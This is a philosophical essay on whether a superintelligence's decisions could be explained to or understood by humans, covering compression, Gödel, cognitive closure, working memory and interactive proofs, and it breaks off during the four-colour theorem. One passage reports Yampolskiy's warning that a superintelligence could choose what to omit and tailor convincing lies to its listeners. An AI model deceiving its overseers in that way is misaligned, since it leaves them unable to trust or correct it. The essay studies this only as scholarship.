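The addition table for numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. At eight bits per sum, it takes 80,000 bits. A computer program of fewer than 100 characters, or 800 bits, can print it. By the same count as before, fewer than one in $2^{79{,}199}$ of all 80,000-bit strings has a description that short, so a table filled in at random would almost certainly not have one. The addition table does because its entries follow a rule.

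Now suppose a neural network trains on half of the entries and then gets the other half right. It could not do this if the entries were random, because the half it had seen would carry no information about the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks can memorise random data but never learn to generalise from it. They treat structure and compressibility as the same thing, and hold that a network generalises to the extent that it has learned or approximated the structure in its data. Since a superintelligence couldn't store every answer, it too would have to exploit regularities, which make a shorter account possible.

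This means we can't draw the same conclusion about trained systems as about random strings, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation that people could use. If a model contained a trillion numbers, a description a thousand times shorter would still contain a billion, and reading one a second without a break would take about 32 years. Much of the information in a system may also be irregular, like people's dates of birth, which no rule can generate.

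A short description may not help, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. Wilkenfeld likewise excludes compressions that a computer could use but a person couldn't, such as a pattern in the symbols of a proof. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can use them to work out the best move in a difficult one. Yampolskiy himself quotes a paper by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague that distinguishes the amount of information in a string from how hard it is to understand.

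He considers letting an AI choose only decisions that it can explain briefly, but rejects the idea because those would not always be the best decisions. How much people would lose depends on how often the best decision lacks a short explanation, and the counting argument includes no estimate of that. A small loss might be worth accepting in some settings. For example, a bank could prefer a slightly less profitable lending rule if its staff could explain the refusals.

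### A mortgage decision with 100 features

Yampolskiy argues that a non-trivial explanation can be accurate or understandable, but not both. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses a mortgage based on 100 features of the applicant, all of which contribute to the decision. An explanation that listed every feature and every weight in the network would be accurate but not much use to the applicant. Naming only the two most important features would be easy to follow, but Yampolskiy calls this inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different based on the top two alone.

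The lender could also give an explanation that is both short and entirely true. Suppose its system adds up points and approves any total of zero or more. An applicant gets −40 for his income and −30 for missed payments. Each of the other 98 features can add or subtract at most half a point, so together they can add no more than 49. The lender can tell him that his income and missed payments put him at −70 and that nothing else on the form could have raised him above −21. This shows that the system had to refuse him given those two features. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out his exact score, but it is still accurate.

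A neural network rarely works by adding up points. The same feature may count in an applicant's favour in one combination and against him in another, which makes a limit like 49 much harder to establish. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not prove that no such explanation exists.

Yampolskiy's theses are about the accuracy of explanations, but the research he cites for a general trade-off is mostly about the accuracy of a model's predictions. It compares types of model and reports that the ones with the best predictions are often harder to interpret. Besides, a pattern that holds often, but not always, can't prove that something is impossible.

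### Gödel's theorem

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of mathematical proof.

1. We can pair the decisions of an AI with conjectures about the natural numbers, and explanations of the decisions with proofs of the conjectures.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true conjectures have no proof.
3. So some decisions have no explanation.

He adds that the pairing need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, but this caveat undermines the argument. Someone could pair a refused loan with an unprovable conjecture by writing them side by side, and the lender could still explain the refusal.

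A pairing that preserved meaning would match the refusal with a statement such as "this program, given this application, returns a refusal". If that statement is true, a record of the program's steps proves it. The record might be enormously long, but that difficulty is unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

In Gödel's theorem, which statements are unprovable also depends on the axioms. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, but a stronger set can prove that statement. If a superintelligence asserted a conjecture that mathematicians' usual axioms could not settle, it couldn't have proved the conjecture from those axioms either. It would have needed other axioms or evidence short of proof, and Gödel's theorem wouldn't prevent it from telling people what it had used.

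### What 100 per cent accuracy would rule out

People can understand something without a completely accurate explanation of it. Meteorologists can't account for every gust of wind, but they can explain that a cold front brings rain by forcing warm, damp air upwards, where it cools and its moisture condenses. Similarly, biologists can understand a living cell without listing every reaction in it, and people can understand why a friend chose one job over another without a complete explanation.

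Yampolskiy accepts much of this and describes people as black boxes too. In experiments, patients with a severed connection between the two halves of the brain often made up reasons for what they had just done, and most of us can't explain how we recognise a face. He takes such cases as support for a limit on all sufficiently complex intelligences. If the limit is that general, though, superintelligence isn't a special case. People might understand such a system as well as meteorologists understand a storm, without understanding it fully.

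Exactness can even make an account worse. Wilkenfeld describes 22 measurements that roughly follow a simple curve, with some random error. A much more complicated formula can pass closer to the points, but it fits the errors as well as the pattern, so it predicts new measurements less accurately. The example applies less well to a machine's cognition, because a network's odd output is something the network really produced, not a measurement error, and an engineer may need to know why it occurred.

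The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends inaccuracy on broader grounds. Science depends on models that scientists know to be false, and Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls the useful ones *felicitous falsehoods*. They help us see features that they share with the facts, and they are true enough for their purpose. A review of her later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers treating planets as points with no size when they calculate orbits. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin adds that many real regularities appear only under idealising assumptions. Someone who included every mountain and crater would have more detail but might never notice the shape of the orbit.

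Strevens reaches a similar verdict, but he thinks an idealised model conveys something true when properly interpreted. For example, the ideal gas model ignores long-range forces between molecules. Physicists use it to explain Boyle's law, which states that halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Strevens interprets the model to mean that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds, which is correct. Elgin concludes, more radically, that truth should not be the basic aim of inquiry, which Nawar (2021) disputes. On either view, people can get real understanding from an explanation that would fail Yampolskiy's standard.

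### When a simplification misleads

Strevens's account also gives a test of a good simplification, which is whether the omitted detail makes a difference to what needs explaining. The answer can change from case to case. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of carbon dioxide to within one per cent. When the gas is compressed to a twenty-fifth of that volume, the law's answer is about a tenth too high. Compressed further, the gas turns to liquid, which the ideal gas model can't explain because it leaves out the forces that hold a liquid together.

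The same can happen with loans. A second applicant gets +10 for income and +5 for her payment record, but the other 98 features add up to −18, so the system refuses her with a total of −3. The two largest features explained the first applicant's refusal, but both count in favour of giving her the loan, so a two-feature explanation would leave out the features that led to her refusal.

There might still be a short explanation. Suppose 60 of the small features all reflect frequent job changes and lower her score by 0.3 points each, while the other 38 cancel out. The lender could then tell her that her work history had outweighed her income. But if the 98 features had nothing in common, the lender could truthfully say only that many small things had added up, and anyone who wanted to know which ones would have to read the list.

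Some approximations are slightly wrong everywhere, while others are right in nearly every case but badly wrong in a few, as Elgin (2022) points out. A small error everywhere would not matter to the first applicant, who was about 70 points below the line, but it could reverse the result for the second. A simple rule that matched 99 per cent of 10,000 decisions would give the wrong result for 100 people. Those with unusual circumstances might be the most likely to get a wrong result, and also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

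Yampolskiy groups together two very different answers that a child might get when asking where babies come from. One is that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, and the other is that a stork brings them. The first answer omits DNA, but a child who believes it can correctly infer that a baby has two biological parents. The stork answer is no easier to understand, and it supports no such inference. An adult listening to a superintelligence might be in the child's position, but would have good reason to care which kind of answer it gave.

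The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. This is a good reply to the claim that an explanation is useless unless it is exactly true, but Rudin's worry remains wherever nobody can tell whether the omitted detail mattered. Physicists can test an idealised model of a gas by compressing a real one and measuring it. A superintelligence might itself choose what to leave out of an explanation, and Yampolskiy warns that it could tailor convincing lies to its listeners.

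Sometimes people can test this without having to trust the system. To check the explanation the first applicant received, the lender could set the other 98 features to their most favourable values and run the application again. One run is enough if the system only adds up points. But if the features interact, the most favourable combination may not be obvious. Even with two possible values for each feature, there are $2^{98}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$, and the lender could try only a tiny fraction of them. So even if the explanation is short, true and easy for the applicant to understand, the lender may be unable to establish that it leaves out nothing important.

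## Whether some ideas are beyond any human mind

The lender's difficulty was that the system had too many combinations of features to try. A different worry is that people might be unable to understand some of a superintelligence's ideas, however short the explanation and however long they studied it, just as a chimpanzee can't learn calculus even from a one-page introduction. Philosophers discussed such limits before the present debate about AI, often in connection with consciousness.

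### The argument from cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks evolution has produced minds, like bodies, in many forms suited to different tasks. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and people grasp things that a monkey can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, although their bodies are full of electrons.

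Cognitive closure is different from ignorance. Nobody in the Middle Ages had the concept of an electron, but a medieval baby brought up today would learn it at school. McGinn says that in trying to explain consciousness we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. That comparison is too weak for his purpose, because five-year-olds can learn relativity when they are older, and he means that humans might never be able to explain consciousness.

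His better example is an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought ours are. Such a mind could never think about atoms, because it could never see one. It could notice that water boils and wonder why, but it could never find the correct explanation, and it might conclude that boiling is a miracle. McGinn thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He believes there is a natural explanation that our minds can't grasp.

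Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every evolved mind has limits. A chimpanzee, for instance, can't grasp calculus however long anyone teaches it.
2. Human minds evolved too, so there are probably ideas that no human can grasp.
3. A superintelligence would not share all our limits.
4. It would therefore think with some ideas that no human can grasp.

Several thinkers have defended the second step. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, describe their arguments before rejecting them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that because natural selection is economical and our ancestors could have children without understanding the universe, there is no reason to expect evolution to have given us brains that can understand all of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. He distinguishes problems, which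 our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) uses the term *epistemic boundedness* for the idea that inborn constraints limit the kinds of problems people can solve, and so what they can know. Boudry and colleagues report that he holds that any finite mind has its own structure, which limits the thoughts it can have. This argument doesn't depend on evolution.

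### Where the limits fall

Pinker and Fodor give reasons to believe that there are ideas no human can grasp, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would use any of them. Fodor's argument also applies to a superintelligence, since it too would be a finite mind with its own structure. Such a mind might even lack some ideas that people find easy.

A superintelligence has to get better results than we do, but it might get them with ideas that people could learn. The copied human mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would start with the same limits on understanding that we have, whatever they are. Other designs might escape some of those limits, but we would still need a reason to think that useful ideas lie just beyond them.

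To show that a superintelligence would think with alien concepts, someone would have to identify a particular human limit and show that a capable machine would exceed it. McGinn attempts only the first. According to Boudry and colleagues, he conjectures that people understand things by analysing them into simple elements that combine in lawlike ways, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. They reply that the conjecture is speculative and has little connection with current cognitive science. Even if he is right, a machine could surpass us in medicine, engineering and diplomacy without solving the problem of consciousness.

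McGinn calls past failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" as evidence of a limit on what humans can understand. He acknowledges that John Locke now seems to have put the limit in the wrong place. Locke thought that our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. He was right that human minds have to work by some principles, and his account of them was plausible, but he underestimated what people could do with them.

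### A barrier at IQ 250

Yampolskiy tries to locate the limit using IQ scores. Nobody has scored above 250, he writes, so people should be unable to understand any concept that requires a higher IQ than that. He thinks the practical barrier may be much lower, because the average IQ is only 100 and people have limited memory and attention. He cites entrance exam scores as evidence that harder subjects demand more ability. On the quantitative section of one American graduate entrance exam, applicants planning to study mathematical sciences average 163 and those planning to study history average 148.

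It isn't clear what an IQ of 250 would mean. Modern tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in $10^{23}$ would score that high, and only about $10^{11}$ people have ever lived. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so nobody could calibrate a test for a level that no one has reached. An older method divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100. It would give 250 to a four-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old, but her understanding would still be that of a ten-year-old.

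The exam averages describe the people who choose each subject, so they are weaker evidence than a test of who could learn it. Still, people differ greatly in how far they get in mathematics, and it would be rash to deny that some ideas demand more ability than others. Yampolskiy accepts, however, that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Newton and Leibniz were exceptional, but millions of teenagers now learn the calculus they invented. A superintelligence could therefore have many ideas that no human would have thought of but plenty of people could learn. Yampolskiy thinks that even understanding an idea could require more intelligence than the cleverest human has. He may be right, but we can't establish that from IQ scores.

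### Weaker and stronger machines

His other version comes from the theory of computation. Computer scientists classify abstract machines by the *languages* they can recognise. A language here is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises it if it accepts every string in the set and no others. The weakest machines, finite automata, have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. No finite automaton can recognise, for example, the language of all strings made of a row of opening brackets followed by an equal number of closing brackets.

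1. Suppose an automaton with $k$ states could do it. Give it one opening bracket, then start again with two, and so on up to $k + 1$.
2. It has only $k$ states, so two different numbers of brackets, $i$ and $j$, must leave it in the same state.
3. From then on, it will treat both cases alike. If it accepts $i$ opening brackets followed by $i$ closing ones, it will also accept $j$ opening brackets followed by $i$ closing ones, which is a mistake.

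A slightly stronger machine, which can also pile up symbols and remove them one at a time, can recognize this language. Yampolskiy suggests that people would be like the weaker machine, and would fail to understand some of what a superintelligence produced because it belonged to a stronger class.

Strictly speaking, this can't be right, because a real superintelligence would have a finite memory and so would also be a finite automaton, with an enormous value of $k$. Yampolskiy concedes that its memory and speed would not be infinite, and that in theory people would be in the same class if they had infinite time. But he argues that in practice, a machine that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory might as well have no limit to people who can hold about seven.

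Recognising a language is also different from understanding it. Anyone who followed the proof understands the bracket language well enough to see why small machines fail at it, but would soon lose count of a long row of brackets without a pencil to keep a tally. Since a pencil solves that problem, the remaining differences between people and the machine are speed and memory, which the physicist David Deutsch thinks are the only possible differences.

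### Deutsch's universality argument

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) gives a four-step argument against the idea that AI might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to it.

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other.
3. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
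4. Technology can remove those limits.

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* applies this to the chimpanzee comparison. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if the problem is speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

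On this view, the chimpanzee comparison fails because chimpanzees aren't universal. Forbes, in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, explains that animals have limited repertoires that only a rare mutation can extend, whereas people can solve problems they don't yet know exist. Deutsch relates the difference to imitation in a 2019 essay. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it can guess what each action is for, and correct the guess if it's wrong. He claims that no other living ape can imitate new and complex behaviour this way.

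A child who has learned to read and count can carry out any computer program one line at a time, and nobody has taught a chimpanzee to do that. This weakens the comparison between chimpanzees trying to understand us and us trying to understand a superintelligence. If the important difference between us and chimpanzees is that we can learn arbitrary procedures and they can't, there may be no similar step from us to a superintelligence. Holding a trillion items in memory instead of 10 is a huge difference, but it isn't obviously a difference of that kind.

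Deutsch also argues that if no computer could remedy our inability to understand something, the world would not be explicable, and that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. But something can be beyond one kind of mind without being supernatural. A mind that can only copy its perceptions could never understand atoms, yet other minds can explain them. Deutsch's stronger objection is that claims about what humans can't understand are arbitrary, since anyone could blame any unsolved problem on a realm that only superhumans understand. That is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but it doesn't show that people can solve every problem.

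We also can't settle whether some ideas are beyond any human mind by looking for one. As one participant in the online discussion points out, no human could think of such an idea if it existed, and "All we can do is notice confusion." Our long record of success doesn't settle the question either, because it includes only things that were within our reach.

All-or-nothing universality is also hard to reconcile with the differences among people. Some people never learn algebra despite years of lessons. If they are universal too, being able to understand anything must mean being able to do so given far more time and help than a human life provides. Alternatively, universality might be a property of humanity as a whole rather than of each person.

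### Thirty-two thousand years of arithmetic

For each word or piece of a word that it produces, a language model typically does one multiplication and one addition with every number it uses, so a large model that uses 500 billion numbers does about $10^{12}$ operations. A person who did one operation a second without stopping would need

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 32{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

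Someone who finished today would have started during the last ice age. The result might be the word "the".

Deutsch could reply that this is only a matter of speed, and that a computer can do the same work in a fraction of a second. All eight billion of us could also finish it in about two minutes if we each did one operation a second and could pass results to one another instantly. But none of us would know from the arithmetic what the sentence was about, and neither would the person who had worked alone for 32,000 years.

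The philosopher John Searle gave a famous example of this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass out other characters, which are excellent answers. He has no idea what any of it means. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, whether a man or a computer runs it. Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

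Searle and these critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, so the answer to Deutsch doesn't depend on which of them is right. If a superintelligence were a program, a person could in principle follow its instructions by hand, as the man does, and predict its output perfectly without gaining any grasp of its ideas.

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts this but points out that Einstein used the pencil to store and correct his work. The important points ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them, whereas the man in the room gets back only more symbols.

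Another participant observes that people can also understand something without calculating it. For instance, multiplying a million sevens together gives a number with 845,099 digits. Anyone can see that this number is odd without working it out, because multiplying odd numbers always gives an odd number.

Deutsch would probably agree that carrying out steps isn't enough to count as thinking, since he reserves that word for processes that create explanations. He also repeats an old joke that a computer is a Totally Obedient Moron, because it has no idea what it is doing or why. A person working through $10^{12}$ operations is in the same position. For people to be able to think anything that a machine can, they must be able to work out or learn what the operations are for, and the universality of computers doesn't establish that they can.

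Deutsch's remaining argument rests on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which all thinkers make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Deutsch infers that any thinking machine would create knowledge in fundamentally the same way we do. But a machine and a person could share this method and differ greatly in how well they use it, as two people can.

### How much a person can hold in mind

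A person might follow every step of an argument and still miss the point because too many things matter at once. Fodor describes a well-known 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how many unrelated items people can repeat immediately after hearing them, which is usually about seven. Fodor compares this, "with all possible crudeness", to a box in the head from which things start to fall out when someone tries to put in more than seven. He doesn't commit himself to the theory, but uses it as an example of a limit that comes from the mind's machinery and not from what the mind knows or believes. A mind with a small box might be able to form every concept it needed and still be unable to combine enough of them.

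Later estimates are lower. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in mind if they can't rehearse or group them. Graeme Halford and colleagues studied *relational complexity*, roughly how many things a person has to relate to one another at once. In 2005 they asked people to interpret graphs showing how the effect of one variable depended on others. People were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

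Miller's own work suggests a way round this, which psychologists call *chunking*. Few people can repeat the digits 101110011001 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to call 101 "five", 110 "six", 011 "three" and 001 "one" has to remember only 5631. The limit applies to the number of chunks, and a chunk can hold a great deal. Scientists and mathematicians do this constantly. Temperature, for example, is one idea that replaces the speeds of countless molecules.

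Chunking depends on finding a pattern. Suppose that whether a drug works depends on five yes-or-no questions about the patient, so there are $2^5 = 32$ kinds of patient. If the drug works whenever an odd number of the answers are "yes", changing any single answer reverses the result. Someone looking at graphs of the data would probably be lost, but anyone who hears the rule can use it straight away. If the drug instead works for 16 kinds of patient that have nothing in common, there is no rule to learn, and doctors will have to look up each patient in a table. A machine that could hold all 32 cases in working memory at once might use the table as easily as we use the rule.

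Chunks also take time to acquire. Suppose that understanding an idea requires learning 20,000 others, each of which takes ten hours. A person who studied for 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would have time to learn only 8,000 of them. She would never understand the idea, even though none of the ideas would be too hard for her. This isn't cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, because she could understand it if she had 100 years to study.

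These numbers are invented, and teachers can often find a shorter route to an idea. Students today, for example, learn calculus without reading Newton, whose presentation is much harder to follow. A superintelligence that taught well might shorten many such routes. Whether it could shorten all of them enough depends on the ideas, and we can't infer from measurements of working memory how many of its ideas could not be chunked.

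### Tools, writing and other people

Boudry and colleagues think that arguments for closure usually make the mistake of considering only a single human brain without any help. Our eyes can't detect X-rays, but film turns them into pictures we can see. Nobody can model the Earth's climate in their head, but scientists do it with mathematics and computers. Writing stores more than anyone could remember. Since people can combine such tools and invent new ones, Boudry and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how much these tools will let us understand.

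They imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that humans evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Our biology has changed little since then, but physicists now understand both subjects well enough to use them. The aliens were wrong because they predicted what people could think from what their brains had evolved to do.

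Boudry and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of understanding that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. People have *representational access* to part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory of it. They have *imaginative access* if they can make intuitive sense of the theory. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube.

People can work out the shape of a tesseract without picturing it. Moving a square in a new direction, at right angles to its sides, produces a cube. Likewise, moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The cube's 12 edges also appear twice, and each of its 8 corners traces a new edge, which makes $12 \times 2 + 8 = 32$ edges. Its 6 faces appear twice, and each of its 12 edges sweeps out a new face, which makes $6 \times 2 + 12 = 24$ faces.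 These answers are certain, although hardly anyone would claim to picture a tesseract as they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics shows the same difference on a larger scale. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody understood it. Boudry and colleagues use it to pose a dilemma for McGinn. If people are closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with having an excellent theory and is less serious than it sounds. If they aren't, then bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence of closure, because quantum mechanics is bewildering too.

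Representational access matters more for understanding a superintelligence than the ability to picture an idea, because people can grasp ideas they can't picture. Physicists, for example, routinely apply quantum mechanics to new cases. Boudry and colleagues report that experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why, and can estimate a result before doing the detailed calculation. They develop this understanding partly through analogies with more familiar things, such as waves, and each new analogy can build on earlier ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, an idea that had itself once seemed bizarre. No analogy is perfect, but students can drop one when they no longer need it.

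Other people help as well. Boudry and colleagues write that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but that the scientific community does. This kind of understanding depends on how people divide the work. In a team of physicists, each specialist understands one part of the experiment and knows roughly how it fits with the rest. The eight billion people doing a language model's arithmetic also work together, but each understands only the sum in front of them.

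Boudry and colleagues conclude that any limit will probably be more like a swamp than a wall. Science may become slower and more expensive without reaching a definite stopping point. They argue that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could show this, since it would have to cover tools that don't exist yet. But they would find it equally difficult to show that some combination will always work, and they accept that parts of reality may remain beyond us.

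They also accuse McGinn of a paradox because he claims to know a lot about something he says we can't understand. This is only partly fair. The bracket proof shows that we can establish what a machine can't do without examining every string it might receive. But that proof depends on an exact description of the machine, and nobody has one for the human mind. McGinn's confidence about where our limits lie is therefore hard to justify, even if it isn't strictly paradoxical.

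A superintelligence would test the optimism of Boudry and colleagues more severely than the history of science has. Physicists had decades to get used to quantum mechanics, and they built the theory themselves from ideas they already had. A machine might produce new theories faster than people could find analogies for them. It might also make accurate predictions without giving reasons in a form people could use, which would leave them with its results but no representation of their own.

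### What it is like to be a bat

Tools and collaboration seem to help much less with understanding what another creature's experience is like. Many bats navigate by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even if we learned everything about how a bat's brain and body work, we might still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive the world this way. If we imagine hanging upside down in the dark, we learn only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

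McGinn counts our inability to grasp what it is like to be a bat as a real case of cognitive closure. He holds that people can form the concept of a type of experience only if they have experiences of that type, so someone blind from birth can't grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what it is like to echolocate. He uses the bat example to support his larger claim about consciousness.

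1. If we had a complete theory of how brains produce experiences, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation.
2. We couldn't understand that without grasping what the experience is like.
3. We can't grasp what it is like, because we don't have such experiences.
4. We therefore can't have the complete theory.

The second step is open to question. A scientist blind from birth might learn exactly which brain processes produce the experience of red and predict when people will have it. McGinn would say she still lacked part of the explanation, but others might say she lacked only the experience. Nagel was less pessimistic than McGinn. He speculated that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that would make them easier to analyse in physical terms.

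Even if McGinn's argument succeeds, it applies only to theories of experience. Humans can explain how a bat finds a moth. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns after a hundredth of a second, and the bat can judge the moth's distance from the delay. Engineers use the same principle in sonar. They can understand this part of the bat's cognition and apply the principle to new cases without knowing what it is like to echolocate.

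If a superintelligence had experiences, some might be as foreign to us as the bat's, especially if it had senses we lack. This could matter if it mentioned such an experience when explaining a decision. But a driver can tell a passenger blind from birth that she stopped because the light was red, and the passenger will understand why the car stopped.

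## Understanding what it produces

A passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing which streets the driver will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used an example like this in 2008 to show how much people can predict about someone more capable than they are. He was developing a point from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. As a young author, Vinge had proposed a story about a man with superhuman intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as intelligent as the character to know exactly what he would think of.

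### Predicting a better player

A club player can't foresee every move a grandmaster will make, but he can use the Elo formula to estimate his score against her. If he is rated 800 points below her, he should expect about one point from every 101 games.

Yudkowsky points out that the club player can't get this prediction from his beliefs about individual moves. Suppose his probabilities for the grandmaster's moves are well calibrated, so that she plays 60 per cent of the moves he gives a 60 per cent chance. Someone who picked moves at random using those probabilities would still lose to her. If each of her moves had a 60 per cent chance, the random player would match all her moves in a 40-move game only once in about 750 million attempts, and some of the random player's other moves would be blunders. The grandmaster's moves will also surprise the club player, but they will usually be good.

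He can predict the result because he knows how strong she is, which is a fact about her intelligence at chess. He also has to assume that she wants to win and that the game leaves room for skill, unlike noughts and crosses, where a careful child can force a draw against a grandmaster. To predict her moves, he would need to know about her cognition, such as which openings she has prepared and how she weighs an attack against a pawn.

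Knowing a little about how a system thinks sometimes predicts its results better than knowing how strong it is. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses, and discovered that KataGo often failed to detect that its opponent was surrounding a ring-shaped group of its stones. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help, whereas anyone judging by KataGo's strength alone would have expected him to lose them all.

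### Checking an answer that someone else found

People can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes only one multiplication. If the number has 600 digits, a computer can still check the factors almost instantly, but no known method would let ordinary computers find two large prime factors in a human lifetime.

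Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Insight can also make a search unnecessary. Anyone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or $90^2 - 7^2$, can write down $(90 - 7)(90 + 7)$. Someone else can confirm the answer by multiplying without learning this method.

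An answer is easy to check only if the claim is exact and the answer comes with evidence short enough to go through. Many true claims have no obvious evidence of this kind. For example, you can show that a map can be coloured with three colours by producing the coloured map, but there is no such simple way to show that it can't be.

### Questioning a much stronger prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that asking questions can sometimes take the place of a short proof. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who may be far more powerful and may be lying. Suppose the prover claims that two networks, each made of 50 numbered dots joined by lines, have different structures, so that no renumbering of one would produce the other. The verifier can't check this by trying every renumbering, because there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ of them.

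1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. She renumbers its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which network she started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover will always be right. If they have the same structure, the renumbered network could equally have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

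Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a more elaborate interrogation works for any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game on a very large board, provided the rules limit the game's length. If White can, a prover with unlimited computing power could convince the verifier of this without taking her through every possible game.

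The method doesn't depend on the prover's honesty, but it has other conditions. The question needs an exact mathematical statement, the verifier has to do her own calculations correctly, and the prover must not be able to see or predict her coin tosses. She must also accept a tiny chance of being fooled. Shamir's result doesn't guarantee that a real machine could do the prover's work, which might take longer than the age of the universe.

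### Convinced without learning why

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover knows how to colour a certain map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ, and he wants to prove this without showing the colouring.

1. He swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, for example. He then colours the map and covers every country.
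2. The verifier picks any border, and he uncovers the two countries on either side.
3. She checks that their colours differ. He covers the map again, and they start over with a new random swap.

If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border would fail the check in each round, so the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Over 1,000 rounds, a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. An honest prover always passes. In each round the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which she could have produced herself, so she can't piece together the colouring.

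The prover has to fix the colours before the verifier picks a border. Computers use encryption instead of covers, which relies on the unproven assumption that some codes are hard to break. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under this assumption, every claim with short, checkable evidence has a zero-knowledge proof. One such claim is that a given theorem has a formal proof of less than a million lines. A machine could therefore leave mathematicians almost certain that a theorem was true without giving them any idea why.

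### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians met a milder version of this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They supposed that some maps need five, and looked at one with the fewest countries. That map can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because someone could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour none of its neighbours has.

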